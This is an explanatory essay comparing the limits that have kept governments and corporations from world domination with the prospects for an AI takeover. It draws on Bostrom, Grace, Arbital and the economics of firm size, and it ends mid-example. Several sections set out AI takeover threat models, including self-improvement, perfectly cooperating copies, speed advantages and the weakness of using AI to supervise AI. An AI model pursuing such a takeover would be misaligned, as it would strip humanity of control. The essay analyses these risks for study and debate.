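# Why no government or corporation has taken over the world, and whether the same limits would hold for AI

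## What taking over the world would mean, and how close any organisation has come

No government, company or other organisation has ever controlled the whole world. This needs explaining, because large organisations can do things that no single person can. A manufacturer with a hundred thousand employees can design and build an airliner, which one engineer working alone could not do in a lifetime. Large states can raise armies of millions. Organisations also pursue goals for decades, gaining money, territory and influence as they do, and some, such as the Mongol Empire under Genghis Khan and his heirs, openly tried to conquer everyone within reach. Yet nearly 200 states exist today, and even the biggest companies must operate under their laws.

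Many people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system more capable than any person could seize control from humanity. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out, as a reason for doubt, that large organisations already outperform any person and have not seized control. How far this comparison applies to AI depends on what stopped the organisations.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

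In the debate about AI, "taking over the world" means gaining control over humanity as a whole, so that nobody who remains, alone or in alliance, could resist or undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this more exact with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The lead could be in technology or in anything else that wins conflicts.

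The other term, singleton, refers to a state of the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

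Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human. He also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, which gives everyone else a reason to join. The people inside a singleton could pursue their own separate aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. So "control of everything" requires that nobody else can overrule or remove whoever is at the top, but it doesn't require anyone to manage everything.

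An agent could have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it, and states could create a singleton by treaty without any of them having had such an advantage. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to turn that monopoly into world domination. Whether it could have succeeded is disputed, since its arsenal was small at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army.

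What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An agent could wreck civilisation, and perish in the attempt, without ever ruling anything, so the limits that have prevented world conquest would not necessarily prevent catastrophe.

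### Limits on size and limits on power

Explanations for why no one rules the world involve either limits on size or limits on power, and people often confuse the two. A limit on size is anything that makes further growth unprofitable or inefficient for an organisation. A supermarket chain meets such a limit when each new branch costs more to supervise than it earns. A limit on power is anything that stops an agent, whatever its size, from getting its way against the resistance of others. Examples include a court that can break up the chain and a foreign army.

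An organisation's size or wealth need not match its power to coerce or resist states. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons restrict what far richer states can do to it. A laboratory of fifty people with a weapon that no state could counter would be more dangerous than the world's largest retailer. A company can also grow enormous without threatening to take over the world, because any government where it operates can tax it, regulate it or seize its property there.

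If economists proved that firms stop growing because large staffs are hard to manage, that would explain why no single company produces everything. But it would be very weak evidence about whether a small organisation with better weapons or plans could overpower the rest. Similarly, an AI system that had no such management problems could grow very large and still face armies, courts and rivals with their own AI systems. Limits on growth and limits on coercion are related, because money buys weapons and allies, so an organisation that cannot grow usually cannot coerce many people either. But this is a rule of thumb, and it depends on how much a small group can do with the technology of its day.

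### The largest companies

Amazon had the highest revenue of any company in 2025, at $716.9 billion, according to Fortune's Global 500 ranking (2026). Walmart followed with $713.2 billion. Only the United States spent more than either company's revenue on its armed forces. World output that year was about $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Amazon's revenue was equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output, and the combined revenue of the 500 highest-earning companies, $43.1 trillion, was equal to more than a third.

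Both percentages are too high, because revenue and gross domestic product (GDP) measure different things. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $4, their revenues add up to $7, but the economy has produced only $4 worth of bread. GDP counts the $4 by adding up each business's value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other businesses ($1, $1 and $2 here). A drug wholesaler such as McKesson, seventh on the Global 500 with $403.4 billion in revenue, buys medicines from manufacturers and resells them, so much of its revenue is value that other companies created.

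In announcing its separate list of the 500 largest American companies, Fortune (2026) equated their $21.0 trillion of revenue with two-thirds of US GDP, although that revenue includes sales abroad and double counts goods that one company sells to another. Value added is the fair comparison, and it can be roughly estimated because it consists mostly of wages and profits. The Global 500 earned $3.39 trillion in profit and employed 70.2 million people. If each employee cost an illustrative $60,000 a year, wages and profits together would come to about $7.6 trillion. That is between 6 and 7 per cent of world output, before adding depreciation, interest and taxes, and it is split among 500 companies that compete with one another and answer to different governments.

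The Global 500 also employ a small share of the world's workers, under 2 per cent of a labour force of roughly 3.7 billion. Walmart has about 2.1 million staff and Amazon 1.58 million, according to a summary of the American list by Someka, a software vendor. Walmart therefore employs about one in 1,800 of the world's workers.

### The largest states and empires

States come much closer. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, or about 25 and 17 per cent of the world total at market exchange rates. China's output is the larger of the two at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The table below shows shares of the world total in 2025, with output measured at purchasing power parity. The output and population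 figures come from the country tables of the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and the military spending figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

| State | Output | Population | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.6% | 4.3% | 33% |
| China | 19.6% | 17.5% | 12% (estimate) |
| India | 8.2% | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Russia | 3.4% | 1.8% | 6.6% (estimate) |
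| Germany | 2.9% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The United States accounts for a third of world military spending, the largest share in the table, but that share has been shrinking. It spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, which probably understates what China and Russia get for their money, since soldiers and many weapons cost less there. The 32 members of NATO together accounted for 55 per cent of the world total, but the alliance is not a singleton, because each member commands its own forces and can refuse to take part.

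Spending is a poor guide to who can impose their will on others. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025, more than twice as much as Ukraine, but by then its invasion had become a war of attrition. Defenders who expect to lose everything will commit a larger share of their resources than attackers usually do, and Ukraine put an estimated 40 per cent of its GDP into resisting.

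Some past empires held a larger share of the world's land and people than any state does now, but even the largest share was only about a quarter. By the usual estimates, the British Empire covered about 24 per cent of the world's land around 1920 and governed a little under a quarter of its people. The Mongol Empire reached about 16 per cent of the land in the late thirteenth century and may also have held about a quarter of the population, though nobody counted and estimates vary widely. Both empires had less central control than these figures suggest. Canada and Australia already ran most of their own affairs by 1920, and by the time the Mongol lands reached their greatest extent, they had split into four khanates that sometimes fought each other.

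Future organisations could come closer than any has so far. Bostrom points to a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He also suggests that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. A badly run state today can lose people to emigration or territory to its neighbours, and can copy what works elsewhere, but a bad singleton would have no outside rivals or examples.

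### Some terms from economics

Most explanations of why organisations stop growing come from economics. Nearly every large organisation is a hierarchy, in which orders pass down through levels of staff and reports pass back up. The number of levels grows slowly with size. If every manager supervised ten people, a company with Walmart's 2.1 million staff would need seven levels below the chief executive, since six would hold only about 1.1 million people. An instruction from the top can lose some of its meaning at each level.

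An agency problem is the loss that arises when someone acts for others but has different interests and knows things they don't. A branch manager who wants a promotion may hide bad sales from head office. Head office can send auditors, but auditors cost money and may have interests of their own.

Buying from outsiders instead of employing people has its own costs, called transaction costs. These are the costs of using a market, such as finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing contracts. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist.

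Economies of scale are reductions in cost per unit as an organisation's output grows. For example, if a factory costs the same to build whether it makes a thousand cars or a million, the building cost per car falls as it makes more. Diseconomies of scale are increases in cost per unit as an organisation grows. They often come from problems with coordination, meaning how well members work together, as distinct from how capable each of them is. Growing from ten people to a hundred raises the number of pairs who might need to consult or quarrel from 45 to 4,950.

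A simple formula shows how the two forces together can set a limit on size. Let a firm produce q units, with a fixed cost F, a cost v for each unit, and a coordination cost that grows with the square of output, dq². Its average cost per unit is then

F/q + v + dq

The first term falls as the firm grows and the last one rises. Average cost is lowest where q equals the square root of F/d, and it rises beyond that point. If d became a hundred times smaller, the lowest-cost size would be ten times larger. If d fell to zero, average cost would keep falling as the firm grew, and nothing inside the firm would limit its growth. Real firms are more complicated, and they can run out of customers before they reach the lowest-cost size. The formula also leaves out armies and courts, so it can describe only a limit on size.

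AI systems may change the value of d. A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once, all starting with the same abilities and dispositions. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that a company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from conflicting values, and could grow much bigger than companies do now. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The essay bases this on reasoning about incentives and gives no measurements.

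Five kinds of limit might explain why no government or corporation has taken over the world so far. Agency problems and long chains of command make an organisation harder to run as it grows. Knowledge of local conditions is scattered among millions of people, and a central planner may be unable to gather it in time to use it. An organisation that grows faster than others can lose its lead as they copy the ideas behind its growth. Rivals can arm themselves, form alliances or go to court. Rulers and owners also depend on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to obey. The first two limits mostly restrict size, while rivals and disobedience restrict power at any size. Copying restricts both, since an organisation that kept outgrowing everyone else would eventually be large enough to overpower them.

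## The argument from corporations and governments

Some people expect AI systems to fail to take over the world for the same reason that every organisation so far has failed. Their argument has four steps:

1. Large organisations are more capable than any individual, pursue goals and seek power.
2. No organisation has taken over the world.
3. Something therefore limits how much power one agent can gather.
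4. The same thing will limit AI systems.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about history. Step 3 is a reasonable inference from them, although the "something" could just be a lack of serious attempts. Step 4 doesn't follow from the rest, because the limits on organisations might apply only to groups of people.

The comparison with organisations can serve as inductive evidence, as a reductio or as a claim about a mechanism. The inductive argument is that many powerful organisations have existed and none has taken over the world, so the next powerful agent probably won't either. A critic can answer that the cases are too few or too unlike AI.

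A reductio shows that an argument is faulty by deriving a false conclusion from it. If the usual argument for AI risk would also prove that corporations will destroy humanity, and they won't, then the argument has a gap. This doesn't settle whether AI is safe, and defenders of the argument can respond by filling the gap.

Anyone who claims that a particular mechanism holds organisations back has to identify it (rival armies, for example) and argue that it would hold AI back too. The critic then has to show that AI would escape it.

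### Grace's substitution

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the comparison mainly as a reductio. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) She begins with the standard case for worrying about superhuman AI systems, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In outline, it runs as follows:

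- Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable to customers, training may produce it by accident, and a system with partly consistent goals may make itself more consistent.
- Their goals will probably be very bad for people. Nobody knows how to specify human values or how to give an AI system any chosen goal reliably, and most goals give an agent some reason to control everything.
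- The future will therefore probably be bad, because such systems could take control from humans. They might do so rapidly, with new technology, or gradually, by accumulating resources.

Grace then restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A corporation that cares only about revenue might serve its customers well at first, but later gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that the public would choose. Since a corporation is far more intelligent than a person, it should also find power easier to get. Grace admits that a couple of parts, such as the point about machine-learning training, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

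If the reasoning were sound, corporations would probably ruin the future. Grace accepts that it points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider those problems existential threats.

Grace also anticipates the objection that corporations are different, perhaps because the humans inside them can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. She replies that the original argument must then include this difference, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations. For example, someone who thinks corporations aren't smart enough needs a premise about how smart an agent must be to overpower humanity, and evidence that AI systems will reach that level, not just that they will be smarter than any one person.

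Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Elsewhere in the essay, she says it seems unlikely at first sight that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, since no other entity has ever done that.

### Whether organisations are superhuman

A large organisation can act against the wishes of even its most powerful members. Apple forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) takes this as proof that the company and the man were different agents, and puts governments, unions and churches in the same class as corporations. But being an agent doesn't make an organisation much better than a person at everything an agent needs to do.

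*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires its overall performance to vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so no existing company or government qualifies. Still, AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that corporations come closer to this form than to the other two.

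Corporations are superhuman only at work that divides into many parallel pieces, according to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. For example, one group can design an aircraft's wings while others design the engines and the cabin.

Experiments on small groups also show an advantage over individuals. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, lists several in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. On the hardest problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had spotted the mistake. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.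 In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

These groups were much smaller than a corporation. AI Impacts also describes the comparison as between individuals and groups of similar average intelligence, so the results don't show that a group can outperform its best member.

Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could choose its strongest player, but its other employees would add little, and it would lose to the world champion. But in 2016, Google's subsidiary DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with AlphaGo, a program it had built. An organisation can therefore get past the limits of its members by building a machine that doesn't share them.

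In chess, large crowds have played champions by voting on each move. Garry Kasparov beat a crowd known as "the World" in 1999, which Arbital cites as further evidence that numbers add little. In 2025, however, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They had five coaches and six weeks, and on the fifth move they came within 700 votes of giving away a piece. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, had beaten about 70,000 people the year before, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The crowd did not win any of these games.

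A simple model shows why extra people help so little on such tasks. Suppose every member of a group proposes one plan, the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, and the group always picks the best one. On average, the best of 10 plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Real groups do worse because their members make similar mistakes and don't always recognise the best plan.

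Numbers don't make an organisation think faster either. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they will finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 per cent of a task can be divided among workers, a thousand workers are about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast. This calculation ignores the time they spend talking to each other. Organisations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retailer Target, where an employee can try to stop a shoplifter at once, but the company may have needed months or years to work out the procedures the employee follows.

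Strategy is probably more like Go than aircraft design. Arbital claims, without offering measurements, that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. In a passage that Pollock quotes in his notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly suggests that some strategic thinking may involve problems whose parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can solve them piece by piece.

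This weakens step 1 of the argument without refuting it. Taking over the world would require a good strategy, but also weapons, supplies and research, which organisations are strongly superhuman at providing. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system only somewhat smarter than von Neumann couldn't match the project alone, so if an organisation with such resources can't take over the world, that system probably couldn't either. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems far more capable than whole organisations.

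### Whether AI could go further than organisations

The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein rely on this last possibility in their reply to Grace. They think what happens as people keep building more capable AI systems matters more than what the first slightly superhuman one could do. People will want AI to do harder and harder things, such as preventing all diseases or winning an election against an opponent who also has powerful AI. Jenner and Treutlein argue that at some point the systems that can do these things will also be able to overpower humanity.

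They say corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because each has relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and lose a great deal through poor coordination. This is the kind of difference Grace asked for. It adds to the standard argument the premise that AI capabilities can keep growing beyond the point where those of organisations level off.

The extra premise needs its own evidence. The capability required for a takeover also rises as everyone else's defences improve, and people might use AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, but they acknowledge that a lot depends on how well using AI to supervise AI works.

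Arbital gives a longer list of differences. An AI system might improve its own algorithms, while a corporation can't redesign its employees' brains. It might also add computing power to a single mind, where a corporation would have to hire more people, who then have to explain things to each other. It might run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It might also think much faster than people do. If the leading AI project were two months ahead of the next one and its system thought a thousand times faster than a human, the system would get the equivalent of about 167 years of human thought before the rival caught up. These are all possibilities, and a system with only one or two of these advantages might still face most of the limits that organisations face.

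An earlier essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argues that organisations are already doing what people fear from AI. The fear is of an "intelligence explosion", in which an intelligent system improves its own intelligence, then uses the improvement to make further ones, until it is far more capable than when it started. According to the essay, many organisations are already more intelligent than any human and try to become more so by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.

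The essay quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk. He said that organisations aren't better than people at everything, and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The essay replies that only skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so a mining company doesn't need to compose music. It also counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so some organisations already have brains the size of warehouses.

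Organisations do improve themselves, but slowly. Bostrom estimates that all efforts to make networks and organisations more efficient raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percentage points a year. At 2 per cent, capacity would take 35 years to double. He doesn't expect human-run organisations to improve much faster, because they have to work at human speed. But if the computers count as part of the organisation, a company that used AI to design better AI would be improving its own intelligence, and its human members might no longer limit its speed. The slow progress of earlier organisations would then be a poor guide to what it could do.

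### Governments as the stronger comparison

Grace chose corporations, but governments are larger and more powerful. Jenner and Treutlein's point about small numbers of people is much weaker for a state as populous as China. Corporations may be fairly harmless mainly because governments are stronger. For example, nobody knows what Amazon would do with nuclear weapons, because no government would let it keep them.

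Including governments strengthens the track record, since even organisations with armies, police and hundreds of millions of citizens have failed to take over the world. But it weakens the reductio, which depends on everyone agreeing that organisations aren't an existential danger. States have built thousands of nuclear weapons and came close to using them in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and many people regard a large nuclear war as a threat to civilisation. If they are right, the argument's implication that powerful organisations could cause a catastrophe isn't absurd.

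One can also question step 2. No single organisation rules the world, but states together govern almost all of its inhabited land. Kuipers adds that corporations control a large part of the world's wealth and can use it to influence the laws meant to restrain them. He describes a future in which people survive but are subject to corporations, as chickens and dairy cows are to people, though he thinks it can be avoided. The standard case for AI risk similarly allows for many AI systems gaining control together over a long period, without any one of them conquering the rest. The failure of individual organisations to take over is weak evidence against this kind of collective takeover.

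### What the track record can show

The value of a track record depends on how many independent trials it contains. If something has had n independent and equally likely chances to happen and never has, its probability each time is unlikely to be above about 3/n (the usual 95 per cent confidence limit). A thousand failures would make any probability above 0.3 per cent unlikely. Ten failures would be much less reassuring, because the exact limit would be 26 per cent.

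Millions of companies exist, but hardly any have tried to take over the world, so the fact that none has succeeded is weak evidence about what would happen if more tried. Grace herself argues that for almost any human goal, world domination would take far too many resources to be worth attempting. Even counted generously, the states that set out to conquer everyone within reach might number only a few dozen.

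These attempts weren't independent either. Amazon and Walmart both operate under US law, so the fact that neither rules the world is closer to one observation than to two. When several empires compete, at most one can conquer all the others, so the rest will fail however easy conquest is. The fact that no organisation has destroyed humanity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it.

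It isn't obvious which cases belong in the record. Introductions to AI risk often point out that humans came to dominate other species and attribute this to humans' greater intelligence, which would make it a case where the more intelligent party did take over. Grace disputes this explanation. She thinks humans owe their power mostly to sharing knowledge and accumulating it over generations, and notes that elephants don't rule over gnats. Both sides can cite a precedent, and choosing between these precedents requires a view about what made humans powerful and what has limited the power of organisations.

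Whether a past limit will hold in the future can depend on its cause, as bombs show. Before 1945, people had set off millions of bombs, but none had destroyed a city on its own, because chemical explosives release only a limited amount of energy per kilogram. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases more than ten million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT, so the long record of chemical bombs was no guide to nuclear ones. By contrast, the failure of every past perpetual motion machine is an excellent guide to the next one, because the law of physics that made them fail applies to every possible design.

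Organisations may have failed to take over the world because their rivals had comparable weapons and comparable people. In that case, an AI system would face the same obstacle as long as its rivals had comparable AI. But if organisations failed because their members had conflicting aims and took years to coordinate, their record would be very weak evidence about an AI system that didn't depend on human members.

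## Why one firm does not absorb the whole economy

Since the 1930s, economists have studied why one company doesn't end up producing everything, even where no army or court would stop it.

When Coase wrote *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), economists usually said that prices direct production. If shipbuilders pay more for steel than housebuilders do, steel goes to the shipyards. But inside a company, a worker moves between departments because a manager tells him to. Coase wanted to know why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and why markets survive if firms can do it more cheaply.

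He argued that firms exist because they save transaction costs, the costs of using a market. A long contract with a supplier also saves repeated bargaining, but the buyer often can't say years ahead exactly what she will need. Employment avoids much of this problem because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later.

### Coase's stopping rule

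Coase gave three reasons why firms don't keep growing until a single huge one saves all of these costs. Each extra transaction may cost a firm more to organise than the one before. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. The firm may also have to pay more for what it needs, for example because capable managers would rather run a small business of their own than a department of a large one. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

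Suppose a bicycle maker needs twelve parts, and each costs the same to manufacture whoever makes it, so only coordination costs matter. Buying a part from outside costs $50,000 a year in searching, bargaining and enforcing contracts. Making one part in-house costs $10,000 a year in management. A second part adds $20,000, a third $30,000, and so on, because the managers have more to keep track of. The company saves $40,000 by making the first part itself, and nothing by making the fifth. It makes five parts and buys seven, and its coordination costs come to $500,000 a year ($150,000 inside the firm and $350,000 in the market).

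The boundary moves when either cost changes:

| Change | Cost of buying a part | Cost of managing the nth part | Parts made in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | n × $10,000 | 5 |
| A trade directory makes suppliers easier to find | $30,000 | n × $10,000 | 3 |
| Better accounting halves management costs | $50,000 | n × $5,000 | 10 |
| The telephone halves both costs | $25,000 | n × $5,000 | 5 |
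| A sales tax adds $20,000 to each purchase | $70,000 | n × $10,000 | 7 |

Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger because it let managers supervise distant sites. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of trading on the market, so the telephone would make firms smaller if it helped buyers and sellers more than managers. He also noted that a sales tax falls on trade between firms but not on the same work done inside one, which gives firms a reason to grow that is unrelated to how well they are run.

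If each part cost $10,000 to manage, no matter how many the company made, it would make all twelve and could go on to take over steelworks and bicycle shops. Coase's explanation therefore depends on management costs rising as the firm grows. If some things were merely harder to manage than to buy, he pointed out, people would still buy and sell those things, but one firm could organise everything else.

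The rule's weakness is that it can fit any outcome. If a company makes its own tyres, an economist can always say that managing tyre production must have been cheaper than buying tyres. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, reports that appeals to transaction costs acquired "a well-deserved bad name" for this reason. To make predictions, economists needed to say in advance when markets would be expensive to use.

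One such prediction is that common ownership has more to offer when equipment has no alternative use. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, borrows the example of an oil well in the desert that sends its oil to a refinery through a pipeline. The well, pipeline and refinery are worth little without one another, so if they had separate owners, each owner could threaten to walk away unless the others offered a better deal. A well on the coast can sell to any passing tanker, so common ownership has less to offer there. Friedman, in *Postscript to Coase*, argues that there is less to haggle over when many sellers compete, so firms should be more likely to make for themselves the things that few others sell. He also expects firms to stay smaller where work is hard to monitor, as with lawyers or teachers, than where bosses can watch an assembly line.

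### The puzzle of selective intervention

These predictions mostly concern the cost of using markets. Oliver Williamson, who spent much of his career on Coase's question, thought that nobody had properly explained the cost of growth. He put the difficulty as a thought experiment, which runs as follows:

1. Two firms trade with each other, and one buys the other.
2. The new owner tells both managers to carry on exactly as before, with the same prices and the same rewards. The merged firm does as well as the two separate ones did.
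3. The owner interferes only where this brings a net gain, for example by pooling the two units' cash or, in Crémer's version, letting them share a car park. The merged firm now does better than the separate ones.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next merger and the one after that, until a single firm owns everything.

Williamson called step 3 selective intervention. Real economies contain millions of firms, so the argument must contain a mistake. The boss's limited time doesn't explain why firms stay separate, because decisions can stay with whoever is best placed to make them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, add that an overworked owner could hire another manager. Williamson rejected his own 1967 model, in which orders lose their meaning on the way down a hierarchy, because it assumes that the people at the top manage everything.

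He located the mistake in step 2. Suppose a manufacturer buys a supplier from the woman who owns and runs it, keeps her on as manager, and promises her all of her division's profit. When she owned the machines, she looked after them because she would have had to pay to replace them. Now she can raise this year's profit by running them hard and skipping maintenance, and leave the repairs to someone else.

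She also has reason to worry, because the new owner controls the accounts. He can lower the price her division receives for its parts, or charge it for a share of head-office costs, until the profit he promised her has disappeared. An independent supplier could refuse such terms and put her machines to other uses, but a division manager can't because she doesn't own the machines.

If both see this coming, they will probably settle on a salary and regular audits. The machines and her income are then safer, but she gains much less from each saving she finds. Williamson calls the rewards of ownership "high-powered" and those of a salary "low-powered", and thinks the difference matters especially for new ideas. If an independent supplier invents a better process, its customers can't expect a share of the profits just for suggesting it. Inside a firm, other divisions will ask for their fair share,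 and head office will find it hard to refuse. Firms are also more forgiving of failure. A company can drop an outside supplier after one bad delivery, but will usually hold an inquiry and give its own staff a second chance.

The owner's promise not to interfere is just as hard to keep. Williamson believed that managers overestimate their ability to handle complex problems, and that some use the firm's resources for their own ends. Courts enforce contracts between companies, but they rarely intervene in disputes between a head office and its own division. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, summarises this as a commitment problem, in which senior managers can't credibly promise to interfere with junior ones only when doing so would bring joint gains. Klein adds that economists disagree about this argument, and even about what it means. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention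 Really “Impossible”?*, calls it one of the most difficult notions in the theory of the firm.

In Williamson's best example, the buyer in a merger tried to do what the thought experiment requires. Late in 1980 Tenneco, an American conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200 employees and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco promised to run it as an independent subsidiary and offered its staff special pay. But head office was slow to define the package, and a Tenneco vice president said the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. By October 1981, Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

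The case fits the theory well, although Houston's staff also had unusually good offers from smaller oil producers, which would give them a share of the revenue from any oil they found. Williamson describes his examples as merely suggestive, and says that firms don't like to publicise failures of this kind. In another of his examples, General Motors bought only 11 per cent of a software company, Teknowledge, in 1984, and explained that buying all of it would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg".

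Similar trouble can arise without a merger. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that tried a very flat, decentralised organisation and found it difficult to sustain because top managers interfered. The essay also suggests that unions, concern for reputation and even steep hierarchies can make such interference harder. If so, firms can reduce the commitment problem, and the more they reduce it, the larger they can grow before it outweighs the benefits of merging.

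### Hanson's "can't" and "won't"

In a 2009 blog post, *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares a dozen separate companies with one company that has the same dozen units as divisions. The big company collects the same accounts for each division, pays each manager by the same performance measures, and issues tracking stocks, which are shares tied to the results of a single division. Its chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination helps. Hanson says that the largest firms are usually too big to be efficient, judging by profit data, though he gives no figures. He asks why they don't adopt this structure.

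Either large firms choose not to run their divisions like separate firms, or something about a separate firm can't be reproduced inside a larger one. Arnold Kling, replying on Econlib, gives the example of the insurer AIG. Its Financial Products unit relied on the parent company's top credit rating to sell credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Kling doubts that the unit could have started as a separate company. Its losses also fell on the rest of AIG, so leaving it alone was dangerous. In a comment on Kling's post, Eric Rasmusen points out that a firm with many divisions has only one share price, which makes it harder for the owners to see what investors think of each manager. Tracking stocks might help, but Rasmusen says that a fully decentralised group with separate share prices is a holding company and no longer a firm.

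Hanson finds it more plausible that chief executives won't leave the divisions alone than that they can't. A chief executive who did so would have little to do and perhaps ought to earn less than the division managers, which few chief executives would accept. They can also justify higher pay by being more active than is good for the firm. Kling suggests they are overconfident, but admits this doesn't explain why they don't lose out to competitors.

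If large firms can't copy small ones, the limit on firm size applies to every owner, but if their bosses merely choose not to, an owner with unusual self-restraint could build a much larger firm than anyone has so far. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which buys businesses and leaves most decisions to their managers, is some evidence that such restraint is possible. Hanson says that the problems don't sound insurmountable, and that people may just not have solved them yet.

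### The property rights theory

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made Williamson's argument more formal. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation that might arise, so somebody has to decide what happens in the cases a contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart define the owner of an asset as the person with the right to make those decisions, which they call residual control. When one firm buys another, the buyer gains residual control and the other side loses it.

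In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so whoever owns the press decides whether it happens. If the printer owns it, he can hold out for a large share of the profit. In the model, the two always reach a deal, because both gain from it. But ownership affects how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

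Suppose the printer could put $30,000 worth of effort into adapting the press and his methods to the publisher's books. No court could check how well he had done it, so a contract can't require it. The effort would add $50,000 to the profit from later print runs, but only if he operates the press himself. Suppose also that he and the publisher always split equally whatever they gain by reaching a deal.

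- If the printer owns the press, he can earn $30,000 of the extra profit from other customers even if talks with the publisher fail. A deal with the publisher adds another $20,000, of which he gets half. He expects $40,000 in total, so the effort is worth making.
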